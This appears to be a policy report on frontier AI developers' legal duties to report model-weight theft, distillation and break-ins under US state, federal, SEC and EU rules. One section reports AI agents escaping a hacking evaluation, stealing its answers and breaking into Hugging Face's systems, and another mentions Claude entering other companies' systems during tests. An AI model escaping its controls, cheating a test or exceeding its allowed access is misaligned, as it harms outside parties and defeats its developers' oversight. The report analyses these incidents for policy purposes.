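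The companies' own training methods make their complaints easy to mock. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading about 7 million pirated books. When Anthropic complained five months later that Chinese companies had distilled its models, Elon Musk joked that they had stolen what Anthropic had already stolen from human programmers.

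Chinese scholars make a more serious version of this objection in Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). They point out that Stanford and Berkeley researchers built the models Alpaca and Vicuna using text from OpenAI's models, and that few people called this theft. They argue that the United States is trying to hold back competitors when it treats Chinese companies' use of the same technique as a security threat.

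The comparison is partly fair, because Americans do distil one another's models. But the Stanford and Berkeley projects were academic research, and nobody has accused those researchers of running thousands of fraudulent accounts.

The scholars' other example is weaker still. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first did not say so. Moonshot had released K2.5 for others to download and build on, so Cursor did not have to evade any access controls. Cursor can be criticised for its lack of candour, but not for adversarial distillation.

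OpenAI has asked the government to help stop others from training on its models' text, and for freedom to train its own models on other people's text. A company that copies others' work can still describe accurately how someone copied its own, so the charge of hypocrisy does not make the reports false, but it is more relevant to what the government should do. If lawmakers protect AI companies' outputs because they cost a lot to produce, authors and programmers can ask for the same protection on the same grounds.

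### How much does distillation matter?

Some people accept the companies' evidence of distillation but doubt that the practice matters much. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She told senators in April that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies distilling American models, but that public information did not show how much they gained from it. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up with American developers (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

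Toner reasons that distillation mostly supplies training data, while a developer also needs algorithms, chips and skilled staff. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but copying a whole model would require its weights. The Fudan University scholars add that DeepSeek has published real advances in model design, including more efficient ways to process long texts. They may have their own reasons to praise Chinese developers, but other researchers can check those advances because the designs are public.

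Mahmood took the opposite view, telling the House committee that Chinese AI development was "largely founded" on distillation. He argued that distillation would explain why Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones, since independent innovation would be unlikely to produce such a steady gap. But developers that learned from published papers, hired experienced staff and bought smuggled chips might also stay a steady distance behind. Mahmood conceded that it was hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

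This disagreement affects policy more than whether distillation happens at all. If distillation is the main source of Chinese progress, stopping it would greatly lengthen the American lead. If it is one source among several, a heavy effort against it could draw attention away from hackers and spies, as Toner warned. That effort could also make American models harder for legitimate customers to use, because systems that catch distillation will flag some ordinary traffic by mistake.

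Toner also warned developers not to use intellectual property as an excuse for withholding information about the risks of their models. She said governments need information such as safety test results and whistleblower reports, which companies could share without helping competitors much. A company that told Congress about thefts it suffered but not about the dangers of its own models would be making a more serious omission than one that left some distillers off a list.

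There is some evidence of this selectivity. OpenAI told Congress about DeepSeek, but it kept the 2023 break-in from the FBI and was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. Lobbying is only one possible explanation, since most companies would rather talk about being a victim than about being at fault. Developers also publicise cases that don't involve China. Anthropic's September report accused officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, of running an influence campaign, which is hard to explain as an argument for export controls on China.

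### Evidence from other companies and the government

The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) noted that Google published its own warning about distillation on the same day that OpenAI sent its memo. Google had found attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities, and these had increased over the previous year. Microsoft researchers had noticed similar activity in 2024, when people they thought were linked to DeepSeek took large amounts of data through OpenAI's service.

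OpenAI, Google and Anthropic see different traffic and compete fiercely, so if one of them had invented the problem, the others could have exposed it. Their agreement is good evidence that large-scale distillation happens, but weaker evidence against any particular Chinese company, because Google's warning about attacks on Gemini does not confirm who was attacking Claude.

The companies are not fully independent sources. All of them sell access to closed models and would gain from less Chinese competition, and Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI. By April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were sharing some information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, so their later reports may draw on one another's evidence.

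When Kratsios released NSTM-4, he wrote on X that the US government, too, "has evidence" of industrial-scale distillation, according to MeriTalk. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September the NSA, FBI and CISA jointly warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

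If the agencies have intercepted messages between a Chinese company's managers, or have a source on its staff, their statements would be strong confirmation. But the agencies might instead be repeating what the developers told them. Kratsios used the phrase "industrial-scale campaigns" two months after Anthropic did, and his figure of tens of thousands of proxy accounts resembles Anthropic's count of 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The government also had its own interests. The Next Web noted that NSTM-4 came out three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. An accusation of theft could be useful in negotiations.

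Companies and officials have already repeated the same claim to each other. In 2025, the House select committee concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation to create R1. The committee had met American industry leaders and received a letter quoting an OpenAI executive, according to CyberScoop. A year later, Mahmood cited that conclusion in testimony to the same committee and said independent reporting had corroborated it. One of the two articles he cited was about OpenAI's own investigation. In the other, Nolan (2025) reported a White House adviser's opinion and warned that OpenAI might struggle to prove its case without DeepSeek's internal data.

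Repeating a claim this way makes the evidence look broader than it is, but the original claim may still be right. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have full records of what happened on their own services, so any investigation would have to start with them. Some of their disclosures were also unflattering. OpenAI admitted that distillation had continued despite its attempts to stop it, and Anthropic acknowledged that people had exploited its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups to set up fraudulent accounts.

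The assessment in the Act could be a better test. Officials would have to describe the attackers' methods to Congress and update their report every year for three years. They would consult the targeted developers, but could also use intelligence the developers have never seen. If their public report separated the developers' evidence from that intelligence, readers could see how far the government's case against each Chinese company depended on evidence from the company's American competitors.

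## When does the law require a report?

American law lets AI developers decide for themselves whether to report most break-ins and state-linked activity. OpenAI sent Congress its memo about DeepSeek voluntarily, and in 2023 it decided not to tell the FBI about a hacker. Three states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain incidents, but the definition they share is narrow. It would not cover a foreign state copying a leading model's weights if the theft injured nobody.

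Developers also have duties under broader laws. A publicly traded company must tell investors about a serious hack, and a federal rule on hacks of critical infrastructure is almost finished. Only the European Union has AI-specific rules that clearly call for a prompt report when model weights are stolen, though the clearest wording is in a voluntary code.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The Illinois law, which the governor signed in July, borrows heavily from both states' laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort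 to regulate frontier AI*.

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. The threshold measures computation rather than ability, so a very capable model may fall below it if its developer trained it efficiently.

Developers must report any "critical safety incident". In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the definition's clause on theft covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". Exfiltration means copying data out of a system. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same words.

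The rest of the definition covers harm from a catastrophe, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have behaved in one of the ways the law lists, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

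The injury condition excludes most of the thefts an intelligence agency would want to hear about. A state that steals weights probably wants to study the model, run it or build on it, and none of this directly injures anyone. Even if the thieves later used their copy to attack a hospital's computers and a patient died, the developer would have something to report only if it could connect the death to the stolen model, which it could no longer monitor.

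If the thieves used the stolen model to empty bank accounts and did no other harm, the developer would have to report the theft only once losses from a single incident passed $1 billion, and only if the model had acted without meaningful supervision.

Even without the injury condition, the wording on theft would not cover OpenAI's forum breach, the hidden recorder or the outsiders' use of Mythos Preview, because none of them is known to have exposed any weights.

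All three laws have a faster procedure for emergencies. When a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This rule applies only if the event already meets the definition of a critical safety incident. If terrorists stole the weights of a model that could help them make a weapon, the danger might be imminent, but the theft would not count until somebody got hurt.

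The whistleblower provisions of the same California statute use a wider definition, under which a theft of weights counts if it results in death, injury, or damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not widen the company's duty to report. The property wording suggests that the legislators knew how to cover thefts without casualties, although the statute does not explain the difference.

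| | In force | Ordinary deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
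| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties.

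A report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain statement of what happened. The states' reporting forms must also include a question about whether the developer was using the model internally. None of the laws requires the developer to identify the attacker or provide indicators of compromise.

The reports are exempt from public records laws. Each state may pass them to the federal government but does not have to, so a developer could comply fully without the FBI receiving a report. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

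Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to summarise the incidents it has reviewed in a yearly report, without naming companies. The first report is due on 1 January 2027 and may give the public a first idea of how often developers use the reporting system.

A developer can also create a reporting duty for itself. Each law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. Breaking their own framework is a violation. A company that promised in its framework to tell the FBI about any theft of weights could therefore face a penalty for not reporting one, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

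### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Arnold and Llerena applied the shared definition to the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so only the definition's wording about deception could cover it. That wording has three conditions, and Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the attack met each one.

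This requirement applies only if the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. They bypassed their restrictions to steal the answers to the test, which looks like cheating, but a model can cheat without hiding it. At the time, OpenAI had not disclosed whether the agents tried to conceal what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task.

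The agents must also have behaved this way outside an evaluation designed to bring the behaviour out. OpenAI could argue that the incident did not meet this condition, because the attack took place during an evaluation. Arnold and Llerena thought it arguably did, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment and apparently had not planned for an attack on a real company.

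Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet. They reasoned that agents able to hack by themselves add to the risk, but that most improvements in AI do too, and that this break-in fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

They may have been too generous to OpenAI on this point. The behaviour the law associates with catastrophe includes unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both on a small scale. A regulator could reasonably argue that the escape revealed a weakness in OpenAI's controls as well as an improvement in its models, and that the same weakness could have let out something worse.

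Arnold and Llerena concluded only that the laws arguably did not apply. Their stronger criticism is that the reporting test is circular. Officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident points to a greater danger, until they have the facts a report would contain. Until then, the developer makes that judgement about its own conduct.

California's law was the only one in force that could have required a report of the breach. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, so any required report would have been due by 4 August. It publicly admitted responsibility in a blog post on 21 July, but that post was not a filing with the Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI may also have filed a report, but such reports are confidential, so the public would not necessarily know.

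### The federal rule on critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Its supporters worried that voluntary reporting had left the government unaware of major attacks, such as the hack of the software company SolarWinds, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*. Under the act, covered companies must report serious incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred. They must report ransom payments within 24 hours.

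These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency missed a legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of September 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October and that the review was still pending on 10 November. Such a review can take up to 90 days, so it could last until the end of December. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

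The law does not mention frontier developers, but the rule would probably cover the large ones. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) explain in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that the April 2024 draft covers any organisation in 16 critical sectors that is too large to count as a small business, as well as smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector. AI is not one of those sectors, but information technology is, and it seems to be the only one that fits a company selling AI models as an online service.

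At meetings in June 2026, many businesses asked CISA to drop the size test, but CISA did not commit to any change. Large developers might still be covered without the test, because the draft's criteria for information technology include supplying software or services to the federal government.

CIRCIA covers the theft of model weights much better than the state laws do. Under the draft rule, a company must report an incident that involves a substantial loss of confidentiality, even if nobody is hurt and the affected system is not itself critical infrastructure. Copying a developer's most valuable files would be a strong example of such a loss. OpenAI's 2023 forum breach is less clear, because a developer could argue that the loss of some internal discussions was not substantial.

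According to Fein and colleagues, a company that reports under CIRCIA does not lose legal privilege, its report is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and regulators cannot use the report's contents to take action against it. The act sets no fine for failing to report, but CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it in court. CISA can also pass information obtained by subpoena to regulators and prosecutors, so a company that waits for a subpoena loses some of the protection that a prompt report would have given it.

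Developers that work for the government may have further reporting duties. The Defense Department already requires contractors to report within 72 hours any hack that affects certain sensitive information. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that similar rules for federal contractors more broadly are nearly complete. These duties depend on whether an intruder affected the government's information or the systems that hold it, so the theft of a commercial model's weights from a separate network might not trigger them.

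A stricter rule applies to companies with a facility security clearance, which they need for classified contracts. The manual that governs them requires them to promptly report to the FBI, in writing, any actual, probable or possible espionage at any of their locations. If OpenAI held such a clearance in September 2026, its call to the FBI about the hidden recorder may have been required.

### The executive order of 2023

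For about 15 months, the federal government also had a reporting system designed for AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their safety test results, who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they protected the weights from theft.

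The order required companies to report regularly on security, but not to report each incident. Still, a company describing who possessed its weights could not easily have left out a foreign state that had copied them. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it never took effect.

The order also directed the department to propose a rule requiring cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train powerful models. The department published a draft but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. States then became the main source of AI reporting laws, although the federal government is responsible for catching foreign spies.

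### Listed companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires listed companies to tell investors about serious hacks. Under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K, a company must file a public notice within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The deadline runs from that decision rather than from the discovery of the break-in, but the company must decide without unreasonable delay.

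The notice must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. It does not have to name a suspected attacker or include technical details that would hinder the response. The company cannot file it confidentially, so the attackers can read it too. The SEC can sue a company for failing to file.

A company can postpone the notice only if the US Attorney General determines that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the SEC in writing. An FBI investigation alone is not enough. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add up to 60 more days for national security reasons. Any longer delay requires an exemption from the SEC.

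Companies usually ask for a delay through the FBI, which passes the facts to the Justice Department. The FBI refuses requests unless they arrive immediately after the company decides the incident is material, so it makes sense to call the FBI before making that decision. The SEC has confirmed that talking to the Justice Department about a delay does not by itself make an incident material.

The department considers whether publication would be dangerous, not how bad the hack was. For instance, a public notice might lead other hackers to the same flaw before anyone knows how to fix it. In 2024, AT&T received two delays after hackers copied its customers' call records. It learned of the theft in April and disclosed it in July.

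Item 1.05 did not apply to Anthropic until it became a public company. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The parent companies of Google and Meta have been subject to the rule since it took effect in December 2023. SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined them when it went public in June 2026, a listing mentioned in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was privately held when its forum was breached, so it had no such duty to investors in 2023.

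The listing gives Anthropic a new deadline. Before, it could tell the FBI about a theft in confidence, or tell nobody, and decide later whether to publish. Now, if it judges a theft to be material, it must publish within days or persuade the Attorney General to intervene. This also covers systems that outside suppliers run for Anthropic, so the company would at least have to consider whether an incident like the contractor access to Mythos Preview was material.

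Anthropic's models are its main product, and investors would probably want to know if a rival state could run a stolen copy. In some cases, Anthropic could argue that an older model had little commercial value left, or that the thieves lacked the chips to compete with the company. Anthropic's size matters too, because a loss that would ruin a start-up might barely affect a company worth $1.5 trillion.

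The rule also has a gap when a developer's own model is the intruder, because Item 1.05 covers unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or information. When Claude entered other companies' systems during tests in 2026, the information at risk belonged to someone else. Anthropic might have to warn investors about such incidents under other rules, for example if it expected expensive lawsuits, but those rules do not set a four-day deadline.

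### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines these incidents by their results, which include death; serious harm to health, property, or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

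If stolen weights aren't used to harm anyone, the theft fits this definition poorly. The AI Office could call it serious harm to the developer's property, but the developer could dispute that because it would still have its own copy of the weights.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is clearer. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to sending the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the exfiltration of weights. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

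Under the code, a company should also report more than California requires. It should describe the chain of events, the harm, its response and the underlying cause, then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Meta must show compliance by other means, and it could argue that the Act does not require a report when stolen weights have not yet harmed anyone.

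EU officials must protect the trade secrets they receive. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act allows sharing with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so officials may still be able to pass information to the United States. Without such an agreement, the AI Office could know about a theft from an American company before the American government did.

The Act's research exemption makes the reporting duties less certain for a model that the developer has not released. If spies stole a model still in training, possibly the developer's most valuable, the developer could argue that the exemption applied.

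### An example: a foreign state copies the weights

Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027, a publicly traded American developer confirms that a group it suspects of working for a foreign state has copied the weights of one of its frontier models. The developer sells the model in Europe and has signed the EU code. The thieves have injured nobody and taken no customer data. On Wednesday 3 February, the developer's managers decide that the theft is material to investors.

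| Rule | Who must be told | By when |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | Nobody, because the theft caused no death or injury | No deadline |
| CIRCIA, if the rule is in force and matches the draft | CISA | Thursday 4 February |
| Defense Department contract rules | The Defense Department, if the theft affected its protected information or the systems holding it | Thursday 4 February |
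| Rules for companies with a facility security clearance | The FBI, because the theft is possible espionage | Promptly |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office | Saturday 6 February |
| EU AI Act, for a company that has not signed the code | The AI Office, if the theft counts as a serious incident | Without undue delay |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Investors, through a public filing | Tuesday 9 February, unless the Attorney General grants a delay |
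| Executive order of 2023 | Nobody, since its revocation | No deadline |

If the developer has no clearance or relevant defence contract, and the CIRCIA rules are still unfinished, the only authority it must report to in confidence is in Brussels. In the United States, it must report to its investors but not to the FBI. The SEC rule still gives it a strong practical reason to call the FBI, because that is how it would ask for more time before publishing.

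Reporting duties vary a good deal by company. A privately held developer with no European sales or government work would not have to tell anyone under these rules until CIRCIA takes effect. Meta would have to tell investors about a material theft, but could dispute whether it had to report to the AI Office.

If the thieves in the example had taken customers' personal data, state laws might have required the company to notify the people affected, and European law would generally have required it to tell a data protection authority within 72 hours. If somebody had died because of the theft, the three state AI laws would also have applied.

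Only the rule for companies with a clearance depends on who the attacker was. For the other duties, it doesn't matter whether the hacker had ties to a foreign government, which is what OpenAI's executives asked in 2023.

### An example: a banned account

Now suppose the developer has lost nothing but has banned an account it believes a foreign intelligence service was using to plan hacks. In most cases it would not have to tell any American authority. The intelligence service used the model through an ordinary account without accessing the weights, so the state laws would apply only if the hacking led to a catastrophe. CIRCIA would cover a break-in at the developer, not misuse of its model, and one banned user is very unlikely to matter to the developer's investors.

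The victims of the hacking may have their own reporting duties. If the users broke into a large electricity company, for example, that company would probably have to report the attack under CIRCIA once the rule was in force. But the company might not know about the attack unless the developer warned it, and CIRCIA would not require the developer to warn it.

Anthropic had signed the EU code before it discovered the GTG-1002 hacking campaign in September 2025. The code may have required a report if the attacks succeeded, because its five-day deadline also covers cyberattacks involving a signatory's model. The "relevant authorities" Anthropic notified could therefore have included the AI Office.

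American sanctions law can also require a report. If the developer holds money belonging to a sanctioned account holder, such as prepaid credit, it may have to freeze the money and report it to the Treasury Department within ten business days. The report would cover the money, but would not have to include what the user had asked the model to do.

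## Which legal and business risks discourage reporting?

When the law doesn't require a developer to report, its managers and lawyers have to weigh the risks of doing so. One of their main worries is that information they give to one agency will reach someone who can use it against the company. Developers rarely say publicly why they didn't report, and much of the evidence comes from other industries. For AI developers, the best-supported risks are attention from regulators, unwanted publicity and uncertainty about antitrust law. The risks of lawsuits, lost legal privilege, lost contracts and a lower share price are mostly inferred from other industries.

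### Regulators and lawsuits

An honest account of a break-in shows when the company noticed the intruder, which warnings it missed and which safeguards failed. The FBI would use the account to look for the hacker, but a regulator that obtained it could argue that the company had violated the state AI laws by breaking its own published safety framework. A letter to the FBI would also be good evidence of when New York's 72-hour reporting period began.

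The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, wrote in May 2026 that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants expect it to bring penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It added that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. The reasoning is sound, although the Forum has an interest in lighter duties.

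Two cases from 2026 suggest that reporting a break-in can expose a company to legal action. California sued OpenAI four months after the company admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In Australia, the prime minister said an inquiry would consider criminal charges over the Medicare break-in. Hugging Face had on its own found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI might have faced a lawsuit even if it had said nothing. But Australia had not noticed the Medicare break-in and might never have considered charges without OpenAI's email. Some of the anger there was about how late the email came, so the case also supports reporting sooner.

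Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that volunteers information can also attract more scrutiny than one that says little. They acknowledge that OpenAI voluntarily summarised the Hugging Face attack, then list a dozen sets of reasonable further questions for the company, including how it detected the breach and how quickly it alerted those affected.

According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 keeps threat information that companies share with federal agencies out of freedom-of-information releases and regulatory proceedings, and it blocks lawsuits over the sharing when companies use designated Homeland Security channels. The Act expires on 11 December 2026, after a series of lapses and short renewals described in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

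This protection has gaps. It suits network addresses and file signatures better than a full account of who knew what and when. The Act bars state governments from using shared indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activity", which is less reassuring to a company that may have broken the law. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) urged the U.S. Congress to clarify that the Act covers AI developers and AI-specific weaknesses.

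The Act also does not prevent a lawsuit over the breach itself. Customers could claim that a developer failed to protect their data, and shareholders could claim that it misled them about its security. Either group could try to obtain the company's report through the courts, which would give them a dated account by its own staff. According to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023), hacked organisations often fear that they will be named in litigation if they call the FBI. There is no public evidence that this fear has stopped an AI developer from reporting, but it became more relevant to Anthropic when the company gained public shareholders in November 2026.

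### Privilege and customers' privacy

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep its communications with its lawyers confidential when it seeks legal advice. After a break-in, the lawyers often hire the forensic investigators themselves, hoping that privilege will cover the findings. If the company then gives those findings to the FBI, an opponent in court can argue that the company has given up the privilege and must hand them over to the opponent too.

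OpenAI called in lawyers and a security firm after the Hugging Face attack, so it may have had privileged findings to protect. It is unknown whether this affected what it told the government. A company can reduce the risk of losing privilege by giving the FBI technical traces but not its lawyers' analysis. CIRCIA's protection for privilege would also help once its rule takes effect.

Customers' privacy matters most in cases of account abuse, where the evidence consists of somebody's prompts, files and payment details. A developer that misidentifies a user could hand an innocent person's private conversations to the police. This could happen when a hacker uses someone else's account, and at least one hacker used Claude entirely through stolen customer credentials. Contracts with business customers and European data protection law may also restrict what a developer can disclose.

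Mitch and colleagues suggested that privacy duties, trade secrets and the fear of exposing weaknesses could make AI developers reluctant to let government experts test their networks. They were not writing about incident reports, but a company would have similar concerns about handing over its logs.

Removing names is a partial remedy. FBI officials have offered to accept anonymised information in some cases, according to National Law Review's *FBI Cyber Officials Suggest Best Practices and Potential Benefits of Promptly Reporting* (2026). This works well for a warning about hackers' methods, but badly when the developer wants the FBI to investigate a particular account holder, because the FBI needs the name.

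### Leaks, lost contracts and the share price

A private report can also become public. In the Medicare case, an Australian minister released the correspondence to parliament, which American secrecy rules could not have prevented. A developer that reports to several governments has to consider each one's disclosure rules.

Axios found that hacking victims also worry that calling the FBI will prompt attackers to publish stolen files. A thief with a developer's research notes could threaten to publish them if the developer reported the theft, although no such case involving a frontier developer is public.

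Early publicity can also attract new attackers before the company has fixed the problem. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes this as a common criticism of laws that require fast public disclosure. This risk is a good reason to delay a blog post but a much weaker reason to withhold a confidential report.

A developer could lose contracts if news of a break-in got out. For example, a bank that sends confidential documents to an AI model might switch to a competitor after learning that hackers had been inside the developer's network. This is an inference, however, and a law firm's account of a meeting with FBI officials, published in National Law Review, suggests that prompt reporting may instead reassure customers and investors that a company takes security seriously.

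The evidence about share prices is better, though none of it concerns frontier developers. Researchers usually compare a company's share price just after it announces a breach with the price they would have expected without the announcement. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) cites a 2004 study by Cavusoglu and colleagues, which found that companies lost an average of 2.1 per cent of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed, that would be about $32 billion.

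That figure is not a reliable forecast, because the study is more than 20 years old and investors may have grown used to breaches. Longer-term effects are harder to measure because many other things move a share price. The study also measured the effect of public announcements, and a confidential call to the FBI should not affect the price unless somebody leaks it.

The SEC's rule may require a listed company to disclose a serious breach publicly, whether or not it tells the FBI. The fall in its share price then results from the breach and the required disclosure, and telling the FBI adds little to it. Companies that could otherwise keep the whole matter secret have the most to lose from a confidential report.

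### How often do hacked companies report?

Researchers usually cannot measure under-reporting because they do not know how many victims stayed silent. The FBI could measure it for Hive, a ransomware group that locked victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them. Agents spent seven months inside Hive's systems, where they could see whom it had attacked and compare this with the reports police had received. FBI director Christopher Wray announced in January 2023 that only about 20 per cent of the victims had reported the attacks, according to The Record's *We hacked the hackers*.

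Wray's figure covered victims around the world (Kochman, 2023, *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push*), so it does not show how often American companies call the FBI. It is still striking because the FBI could do a lot to help these victims. Agents took Hive's decryption keys and gave them to hundreds of victims, some in the middle of an attack. Former officials told Axios they had expected an even lower reporting rate.

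An IBM report that FBI officials cited found a higher rate, with 40 per cent of ransomware victims involving law enforcement in 2025, down from 53 per cent in 2024. The Hive and IBM figures cover different groups of victims, so the gap between them does not show that reporting has improved since 2023.

Neither figure measures how often AI developers report break-ins. A ransomware victim knows about the attack because its files stop working, while a victim of espionage may never notice. Developers also employ more security specialists than a typical school or hospital, so they are better at detecting hackers but need the FBI's help less.

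In a 2021 survey by the security company Talion, about 45 per cent of cybersecurity professionals thought involving law enforcement would slow the recovery of data and distract their technical staff. Axios also reported a fear that agents would demand overly broad access to a company's network. Adam Flatley of the security firm Redacted said the FBI usually just wants to identify the attackers and recover lost money. If he is right, better information about what the FBI wants might make companies less reluctant to report, though they would still fear lawsuits.

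Some reports are late more because they are hard to prepare than because companies fear the consequences. The review *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026) covered 14 academic sources and found that delays persist in Europe despite legal deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. One cause was the gap between what forensic investigators produce and what the legal forms require. An investigator may know which server a hacker reached long before anyone can state how many people the break-in affected.

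### A simple decision model

A company that cares only about its own interests will report when the expected value of government help and avoided penalties exceeds the expected losses from reporting. The expected value of each gain or loss is its size multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a developer discovers that a hacker has copied some research notes, and no law requires a report. All the figures below are illustrative.

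| Result of reporting | Probability | Amount | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI's help prevents a further loss | 10% | $40 million | $4 million gain |
| The company avoids a penalty for silence | 0% | None | $0 |
| Staff and lawyers spend time on the report | 100% | $0.5 million | $0.5 million cost |
| The report leaks and harms the business | 5% | $100 million | $5 million cost |
| A regulator or plaintiff uses the report | 2% | $50 million | $1 million cost |

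The expected gain from reporting is $4 million and the expected cost is $6.5 million, so the company stays silent. The zero in the second row is realistic for information covered by the 2015 Act, because the U.S. Code rules out liability under the Act for choosing not to share it.

If a law required the report, with a fine of $1 million for silence and a 20 per cent chance that the state finds out, the expected gain from reporting would rise by only $0.2 million. The fine would have to exceed $12.5 million to change the decision. Better confidentiality would be more effective. If the chance of a harmful leak fell from 5 to 2 per cent, the expected cost would drop to $3.5 million and the company would report even without a fine.

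More useful help from the FBI would also change the decision. If the FBI had a 50 per cent chance of preventing the loss in the example, its help would have an expected value of $20 million, far more than the costs. The chance might be that high if, for instance, the FBI could arrest the suspect, as it did in the recorder case.

The example also shows why a company's choice can be bad for everyone else. Suppose the report would let the FBI warn other developers and save them $30 million. That benefit is much larger than the company's costs, but the company does not count it when deciding whether to report.

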